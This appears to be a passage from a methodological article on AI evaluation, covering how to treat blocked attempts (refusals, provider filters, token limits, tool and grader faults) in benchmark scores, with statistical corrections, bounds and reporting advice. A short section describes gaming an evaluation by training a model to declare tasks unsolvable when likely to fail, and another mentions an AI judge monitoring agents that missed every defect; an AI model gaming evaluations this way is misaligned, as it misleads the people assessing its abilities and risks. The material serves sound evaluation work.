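These results are much worse than those for refusals. Only about one in six of GPT-5.4's tool-failure flags was correct. Failed commands are common in agent runs, and a scanner can't judge them without information about the test's purpose. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 often reported missing software packages as a fault, although installing them is part of the task. The human labels are also imperfect, because reviewers sometimes disagreed, and on the test set they could see the scanner's output before they graded.

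The scanners still found real blocks. Some CORE-Bench tasks did not specify how many digits to report, so the grader rejected correct numbers. In another task, the grader accepted "blue" as the colour of a line but not "light blue".

More context makes scanners more reliable. CAISI's guidance on finding agents that cheat reports that its reviewing models had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI also gave them the outcome and the intended solution, and combined the verdicts of several models. With Mohl and colleagues' tool-failure scanners, counting a flag from either model raised sensitivity only to 0.78 and lowered specificity to 0.83.

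### Removing half of a benchmark

Log labels can greatly change a score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is a good clue that a task is broken, because stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard.

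Researchers gave language models the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the recorded result, and asked whether the attempt should have passed. They then checked each question by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

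The measure was the share of tasks an agent would solve five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the 25 flawed tasks was therefore about 1.6%, so most of them were close to structural zeros.

The search concentrated on tasks that agents nearly always failed, so removing 25 such tasks would almost double the average whether or not they were flawed. Evidence of flaws therefore has to come from the manual checks, which are supported by another team's independent discovery of many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues also advise against causal claims without an experiment. A label can show that a tool crashed during a failed attempt, but not that the attempt would have passed if the tool had worked.

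### Correcting the labels for errors

If an evaluator knows how often a scanner makes mistakes, simple algebra can correct the blocking rate. Let *q* be the share of attempts that the scanner labels as blocked, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The labelled attempts are a mixture of blocked attempts that the scanner caught and unblocked ones that it flagged by mistake:

*q* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

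Solving for π gives

π = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

Suppose a scanner with GPT-5.4's error rates for tool failures labels 200 of 1,000 attempts as blocked. Then π is (0.20 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.09/0.63, or about 14%. Of the 200 labelled attempts, about 106 were really blocked and 94 were false alarms, and the scanner missed another 37. The correction gives the overall rate but doesn't show which labelled attempts are false alarms, so the evaluator still can't calculate valid-only accuracy by dropping the labelled attempts.

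The corrected π is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Mohl and colleagues had only ten confirmed tool failures, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Over that range, the corrected π in the example falls from 29% to 10%. They calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed faults, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a fault. Their grade of 2 also includes faults that did not affect the result, so it does not match the definition of a block.

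A scanner that barely beats chance makes the correction nearly useless. For Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures, Se + Sp − 1 is 0.09, so raising the labelled share from 10% to 11% raises π from 22% to 33%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability. It also notes that error rates measured on one model's outputs apply to another model only if the judge treats both alike, which is doubtful if one writes in an unusual style.

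The formula gives a negative rate when the labelled share is below 1 − Sp, the share expected from false alarms alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 0.968, and set the corrected figure to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2%. Such a zero can be badly wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction could have recovered them from its output.

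Ruling out frequent blocking takes less work than measuring it. If 5% of transcripts had a fault and a human reviewer noticed 80% of the faults, each transcript would have a 4% chance of producing a confirmed fault. The chance of finding none in 75 transcripts would be about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend reading about 75 transcripts, or about 120 with a scanner that catches half of the faults.

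### Repairing the harness and rerunning

The most direct way to test a suspected formatting obstacle is to remove it. If the fault occurs after the model has finished its answer, the evaluator can rescore the existing outputs without running new attempts. *PromptPort* (2026) asked models to extract details of cameras and lenses as JSON, and scored the same outputs before and after a program stripped stray formatting. The score rose from 0.421 to 0.588 for Qwen-7B and from 0.685 to 0.745 for Gemma-9B.

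Other faults, such as a broken tool or a low token limit, require new attempts. A fair comparison runs all the tasks, passed and failed, through both the old and the new harness. Rerunning only the failures raises the score even if the repair does nothing. For example, a system with a 50% chance of success on each attempt will fail about 50 of 100 tasks if it tries each one once. Rerunning those failures in the unchanged harness would produce about 25 more successes, and the score would appear to rise from 50% to 75%.

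A second danger is choosing the repair by its effect on the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 50 tasks, and the system has a 50% chance on every task with every prompt. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average, by luck alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the same data as the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. Its guidance of July 2026 suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

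- a handful of tasks, perhaps two to five, for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the tasks for choosing prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

Under the guidance, evaluators should also record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and decide whether each bug is serious enough to justify rerunning the affected parts.

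Keeping tasks apart makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks might leave only 25 for the final set, and the 95% interval for a score near 50% would then be about 20 points either way. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks matters more. Fixing an obvious bug, such as a parser that can't read commas, needs much less protection than searching through dozens of prompts.

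If the score rises after a repair, the old harness was probably lowering it, provided the repair changed nothing else that affects the score. But a higher token limit also lets the model reason for longer, a new tool may do part of the task, and a more tolerant grader may accept wrong answers. The evaluator can check a grader by giving it answers known to be wrong. If the score doesn't rise, the system may lack the ability, or the harness may have another problem. For example, repairing the parser won't help if the token limit has already cut the response short.

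### What perfect labels leave open

Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts and the evaluator knows that 300 were blocked. Of the other 700, 420 were correct and 280 were wrong. Zero-filled accuracy is 42% and valid-only accuracy is 60%. Either figure could differ from the success rate the system would have had with no attempts blocked, because the evaluator doesn't know how the 300 blocked attempts would have turned out.

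If *x* is the share of those 300 that would have succeeded, the unblocked success rate is

0.42 + 0.3*x*.

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the rate lies between 42% and 72%. Zero-filled accuracy assumes that *x* is 0, meaning every blocked attempt would have failed. Valid-only accuracy assumes that *x* is 0.6, the success rate among the unblocked attempts.

The economist Charles Manski proposed this way of handling missing data in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, which is 30 points here. More attempts would not narrow it. *JudgeSense* reports ranges of this kind because one of its AI graders declined a quarter of the items on one task, while another declined none of the same prompts. A change of wording could also make a grader decline, so comparing wordings only on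 the items it answered would mean comparing different sets of items.

Modest assumptions can narrow the range. If blocks mostly occur on harder tasks, the blocked attempts would have succeeded no more often than the others, so *x* is at most 0.6 and the range becomes 42% to 60%. This assumption is reasonable for token limits but harder to defend for refusals, which may depend on a single word in the task.

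A second format can also help if we assume that the format affects blocking but not p. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) describes the general method, in which such a format would be called an *instrumental variable*. Suppose the same 1,000 tasks in another format produce 200 blocked attempts and 560 successes, which puts p between 56% and 76% in that format. If p is the same in both formats, it must lie in both ranges, so it is between 56% and 72%. The assumption would be false if the ranges didn't overlap, apart from sampling error, but an overlap doesn't prove it, and many answer formats do change p.

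### A joint model of blocking and ability

The range narrows to a single estimate if the evaluator can predict how the blocked attempts would have gone. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were divided equally between easier and harder tasks, as in this invented breakdown:

| Tasks | Attempts | Blocked | Correct | Valid-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 500 | 50 | 360 | 80% |
| Harder | 500 | 250 | 60 | 24% |

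If blocked attempts would have succeeded as often as unblocked ones of the same difficulty, 40 of the 50 blocked attempts on easier tasks would have been correct, and 60 of the 250 on harder tasks. Adding these to the 420 observed successes gives 520, or 52%, which is below the 60% accuracy on valid attempts alone.

Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, developed a more general version for tests and questionnaires with missing answers. It estimates two models at once, one for the answers and one for whether each answer is missing. In the simplest form, both are Rasch models:

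log-odds of success = *θ* − *β*

log-odds of a missing answer = *ξ* − *δ*

Here *θ* is a test taker's ability and *β* is a question's difficulty. *ξ* is the test taker's tendency to skip questions, and *δ* is higher for questions that people seldom skip. The model also estimates the correlation between *θ* and *ξ*. In an AI evaluation, the test takers would be AI systems and the missing answers would be blocked attempts. The evaluator would estimate a task's difficulty from the systems that weren't blocked on it, and a system's ability from the tasks on which it wasn't blocked.

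*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* calls the key assumption *latent ignorability*. Given *θ*, *ξ* and the observed answers, whether an answer is missing must not depend on whether it would have been correct. Random server crashes satisfy this assumption. A token limit can violate it, because a response that has gone wrong may continue until the limit cuts it off, while a correct response to the same task finishes in time.

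In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated what happens when the assumption fails. They generated answers from 3,000 people to 32 questions, removed about 30% of the answers in different ways, and compared three methods of estimating average ability. The table gives the average error on the log-odds scale, where an error of 0.93 would turn a true 50% chance of success into an estimated 72%.

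| Why answers were missing | Missing counted as wrong | Missing left out | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The person's tendency to skip | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 45% of wrong and 15% of correct answers removed | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 60% of wrong and no correct answers removed | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The joint model is accurate in the first two rows, where its assumption holds. In the last two, it is hardly better than leaving the missing answers out. When every missing answer would have been wrong, simply counting them as wrong is exactly right. No method is accurate in the third row, which may be the most realistic for token limits.

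Pohl and Becker fitted the joint model to data generated with and without its assumption. The usual measures of fit looked equally good in both cases, so they didn't show whether the assumption held. The model did detect a link between ability and missing answers, but not what caused it.

Estimating how ability and blocking vary together also requires many test takers, but AI evaluations usually compare few systems. In simulations of missing answers on language-model benchmarks, Qu and colleagues used between 200 and 5,000 models, while a typical evaluation has perhaps a dozen.

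A small experiment can estimate *x* instead of assuming it. In the example with 300 blocked attempts, the evaluator could pick 60 at random, repair whatever blocked them and count the successes. If 21 succeed, *x* is about 35%, and the unblocked success rate is about 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 52.5%. With sampling error, the range is about 49% to 56%, compared with 42% to 72% without the experiment. The evaluator can regrade the original answer after a parser error, or run a fresh attempt if a file was missing. If the response hit a token limit, continuing it is better than starting again, because a fresh attempt might avoid the mistake that made the first one so long.

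## How the split changes scores, rankings and risk decisions

Evaluators can rarely repair and rerun every blocked attempt, so they need a rule for scoring the ones they leave unrepaired. Their choice of rule can change which model ranks first and whether a run of zeros counts as evidence that a model is safe.

### How evaluators treat unusable outputs now

*Omni2Web*, a test of building websites from audio and video, scores unusable outputs as zero. Excluding them kept the same leaders but changed the order further down. In direct web page editing, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had no unusable outputs and ranked ninth with 29.56 points out of 100. Excluding unusable outputs raises MiniMax-M3 from 29.49 to 30.73 and MiMo-V2.5 from 28.79 to 29.60, so Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus drops to eleventh. The three scores are too close for either order to mean much.

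Refusing also scores lower here than returning the page unchanged, although neither involves any edits. A fifth of the marks are for leaving unrelated content alone, so a model that returned the page unchanged would get at least 20 points, while one that refused would get zero. Two other models have no score for direct editing because the input was too long for them. The researchers could equally have recorded 918 blocked attempts for each and given both a zero.

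In their study of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead dropped every response that the grader could not score. They also dropped questions that went unanswered or on which all models got the same result, which reduced the set from 5,255 to 5,067. One analysis needed a valid score for every remaining question on every benchmark, and only 134 of the 192 models qualified.

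Dropping questions that every model fails is reasonable when comparing models, because those questions don't help tell the models apart. In a test of dangerous abilities, though, the dropped questions would include the hardest tasks and any that the harness had blocked for every model.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried a model close to a zero-inflated one, an item response model with an upper limit on the chance of success. A constant blocking rate for a question would produce such a limit. Once they penalised the extra parameters, the model fitted none of the eight benchmarks better than the simpler model did. This is only weak evidence against blocking, because they had already removed the responses that the grader couldn't score.

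Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs before analysing their logs, and suggest rerunning tasks that a model refused. They think the choice between excluding affected runs, filling in missing values and using the incomplete data depends on the goal of the analysis.

Official guidance also leaves the choice open. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to categorise failures such as formatting errors and refusals, but doesn't prescribe a score for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists a section on analysing and reporting results but doesn't mention unusable outputs.

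### Statistical models with one process for every zero

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends statistical models for benchmark scores. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar questions. Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which in its simplest form is a Rasch model whose question difficulties are random draws from a wider population of questions. They applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

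The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their results on the table problems varied more between questions, but less between repeated attempts, than on the arguments. A persistent block would increase the variation between questions, while a per-attempt block would make repeated results less consistent.

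Neither the summary nor the abstract of NIST AI 800-3 mentions a separate process for zeros. In a mixed model without such a process, a question that the harness always blocks looks extremely difficult.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses related models that share information between tasks, subject areas and AI systems. One example covers four AI models, each run about ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On most tasks, the attempts either all failed or all passed. As on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one.

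HiBayES has no separate process for zeros either. Luettgau and colleagues interpret tasks that always fail or always pass as too hard or too easy to be informative. That is plausible, since blocking can't explain the tasks that always pass, but a missing tool could explain some of the tasks that always fail.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose two models make 1,000 attempts each. Model A is blocked in 10% of its attempts and succeeds in half of the rest. Model B is blocked in 40% and succeeds in 70% of the rest.

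| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 420 |
| Wrong | 450 | 180 |
| Blocked | 100 | 400 |
| Zero-filled accuracy | 45% | 42% |
| Valid-only accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Possible success rate with no blocking | 45–55% | 42–82% |

A leads by 3 points if blocked attempts count as failures, and B leads by 20 if they are left out. In general, the model with the higher *p* gets the lower zero-filled score when

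*p*_B / *p*_A < (1 − π_A) / (1 − π_B).

Here the left side is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and the right side is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If both models had the same blocking rate, the right side would be 1 and the order could not change. Differences in blocking between models therefore matter more for a ranking than the overall amount of blocking.

The ranges in the last row overlap, so the counts alone don't prove that B is better. If half of A's blocked attempts would have succeeded, A's success rate without blocking is 50%, and B beats it if more than 80 of its 400 blocked attempts would have succeeded. If all of A's blocked attempts would have succeeded, B needs more than 130. B succeeded in 70% of its other attempts, so A is better only if the blocks fell on tasks that were much harder for B.

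The three GPT-5.6 models that refused many of the Cybench hacking challenges ranked Luna, Terra, Sol when refusals counted as failures. The order reversed to Sol, Terra, Luna when only valid attempts counted, and the models also ranked in this order after the account passed OpenAI's verification check. Valid-only accuracy apparently gave the better ranking, although only two successes out of 117 attempts separated Sol and Terra after verification.

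### What a buyer needs to know

A company that will use a model exactly as tested should compare zero-filled accuracy, so it would choose A. But few buyers have to use the tester's harness. If the company can reduce B's blocking rate from 40% to below 36%, B becomes the better choice. If the software instead retries once whenever an attempt is visibly blocked, and blocks occur independently, B succeeds 59% of the time and A about 50%.

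The harm a wrong answer does also matters. A gives a wrong answer in 45% of attempts and B in 18%. A company that can pass an error message to a human but can't easily catch a wrong refund might prefer B even without retries.

A researcher studying what the models have learned needs *p* itself and the range of values it could take given the blocked attempts. A risk assessor needs the worst case, which for a dangerous ability is the highest *p* that the evidence allows in any format an adversary could use. The International Network recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

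### No successes in fifty attempts

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 50 times and never succeeds. If its success rate were 5.8%, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 5%, and a higher rate would make the result even less likely. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore 5.8%. For *n* attempts without a success, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

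This is a limit on the success rate as delivered, (1 − π)*p*. If the logs show that the provider's filter stopped 40 of the attempts, only the other 10 provide information about *p*, and the limit on *p* is about 26%.

A persistent block is worse because one cause, such as a missing file, can produce all 50 zeros. Let *b* be the chance that this happened. The probability of seeing no successes is then

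*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

If *b* is 5% or more, this probability never drops below 5%, even when *p* is 1, so no number of failures can rule out any value of *p* at the 95% level.

| What the evaluator knows about the 50 zeros | 95% upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|
| No attempt was blocked | 5.8% |
| 40 attempts were blocked and 10 were not | 26% |
| Each attempt had an independent 80% chance of a block | 29% |
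| There is a 2% chance that one cause blocked all 50 | 6.7% |
| There is a 5% or higher chance that one cause blocked all 50 | 100% |

A long run of zeros can make a persistent block more likely. If an assessor starts with a 10% chance of a persistent block and considers every value of *p* equally likely, 50 failures raise the chance of a block to 85%, because an unblocked model with a randomly chosen *p* would rarely fail every time. If the assessor keeps the 10% but starts with an even chance that the model lacks the ability completely, the chance of a block rises to only 18%, and the assessor can't tell from the zeros alone which starting point is right.

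Other evidence can bring *b* down, which extra attempts can't do. Running a reference solution in the same harness can rule out a broken task, and reading a few transcripts will often reveal a refusal or a broken tool. These checks take little work compared with running hundreds of extra attempts.

Even the 5.8% limit may not be reassuring. If *p* is that high, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the limit on *p* below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 unblocked attempts without a success.

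Pooling results from several formats can understate the risk. Suppose a model fails 50 unblocked attempts in each of four formats. Pooling all 200 gives an upper limit of 1.5%, but that limit applies to the average *p* across the formats. An attacker would use the format with the highest *p*, where the limit is still 5.8%, because *p* could be zero in the other three.

Some safety policies set a threshold score above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25% and ask whether 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% dangerous. They recommend judging the whole range of plausible values instead of a single number. Blocking can shift a score by much more than the gap between 24.9% and 25.1%. A model with a zero-filled accuracy of 20% and a blocking rate of 30% has a valid-only accuracy of about 29%, above the threshold. Running more attempts would narrow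 the interval around 20% but wouldn't correct for the blocking.

### Repair or statistical modelling

The main objection to zero-inflated models is that an evaluator who suspects the harness is at fault should fix it instead. Fixing it gives actual results for the blocked attempts, while a zero-inflated model relies on assumptions about *p* that often can't be tested from the scores.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led the evaluation organisation METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Both faults were in the scoring, so an evaluator with the saved outputs could correct the scores exactly.

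Kirgis and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a well-built benchmark would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that even careful evaluators can't foresee everything an agent will do in a long task. This is a good reason to read logs but a weak reason to use zero-inflated models, because an evaluator who finds a fault in the logs can usually fix it.

Sometimes repair is impossible. A developer may have withdrawn the model or changed it without renaming it, and outside evaluators usually can't switch off a provider's filter. Repair can also be expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. For archived results, the analyst has only what the original evaluator kept.

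| What the archive contains | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|
| One average score | Only the product (1 − π)*p* |
| Several results per task | A maximum for the share of persistently blocked tasks, if blocked attempts never score |
| Counts of blocked attempts | Both accuracies, and a range for the success rate without blocking |
| Full outputs | A corrected score, if the fault occurred after the model answered |

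The reordering in *Omni2Web* comes from counts of valid and unusable outputs. Readers can recalculate each model's score from the published table of these counts, without access to the models or their outputs.

A zero-inflated model is most useful in the second row of the table, where there are repeated results but no logs. Its estimate of π still depends on how *p* varies between tasks, so the analyst should fit several versions of the model and report how much their estimates differ. When logs exist, the model can help the analyst decide which to read first by flagging tasks that a system fails far more often than expected from its other results.

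### Excusing a weak model

Attributing failures to the format can also make a weak model look capable. Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 tasks. The first answers the remaining 60 incorrectly, while the second answers 10 incorrectly and declares 50 unsolvable. If the evaluator counts those 50 as blocked by the format, valid-only accuracy is 40% for the first model and 80% for the second. A developer could exploit this rule by training a model to quit whenever it was likely to fail.

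Checking only the failures for blocking has a similar effect. Suppose nothing was blocked, but the evaluator wrongly labels half of each model's failures as blocked. A model that succeeds 5% of the time then gets a valid-only accuracy of 9.5%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 89%. The weaker model's score almost doubles because it fails more often, so more of its attempts are excluded.

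The evaluator can catch some of these mistakes by applying the same labels to successful attempts. If the label "tool failure" is also common in those attempts, it is being applied to errors that a capable agent can work around. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often each label occurs among passes and failures before drawing any conclusion from it.

Writing the labelling rules before seeing the scores also helps. The International Network describes such *preregistration*, in which researchers agree on their methods before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations.

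Some cases will stay unclear. Counting them as failures is safer when claiming that a model is good enough to buy, but treating them as blocked is safer when claiming that it lacks a dangerous ability, because they provide no evidence of inability. On the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, a 1 usually means that the model behaved safely, so excusing zeros would make an unsafe model look safer.

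### What a report should publish

An evaluation report should give readers enough information to recalculate the scores under a different rule for blocked attempts. This requires four things:

- **The result of every attempt.** Each row should identify the task, the model version, the provider, the delivery format and the limits. It should also record whether safeguards were on. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and any AI grader, along with the version of the evaluation code.
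- **The reason for every zero.** Useful categories include a wrong answer, a refusal by the model, a provider's filter, a token limit, a tool fault, a parser error and "unclear". If a scanner assigned the reasons, its error rates belong in the report.
- **Both accuracies.** Zero-filled and valid-only accuracy should appear side by side, with the number of attempts behind each.
- **A sensitivity analysis.** The report should give the range of success rates that the blocked attempts leave possible, and state how those attempts would have to turn out to change the ranking or cross a risk threshold.

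Publishing every transcript could leak test questions, trade secrets or personal data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details or giving independent evaluators controlled access, and they want evaluators to release logs by default for new models and benchmarks. A table of results and reasons is much less sensitive than the transcripts, so evaluators can often publish it even when the full logs must stay private.

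If a model never succeeds, the report should state how many attempts were informative. For the hypothetical dangerous task, "0%" is inadequate. A better result would be "0 successes in 50 attempts, of which a provider's filter blocked 40; the 95% upper limit on *p* from the other 10 is 26%".
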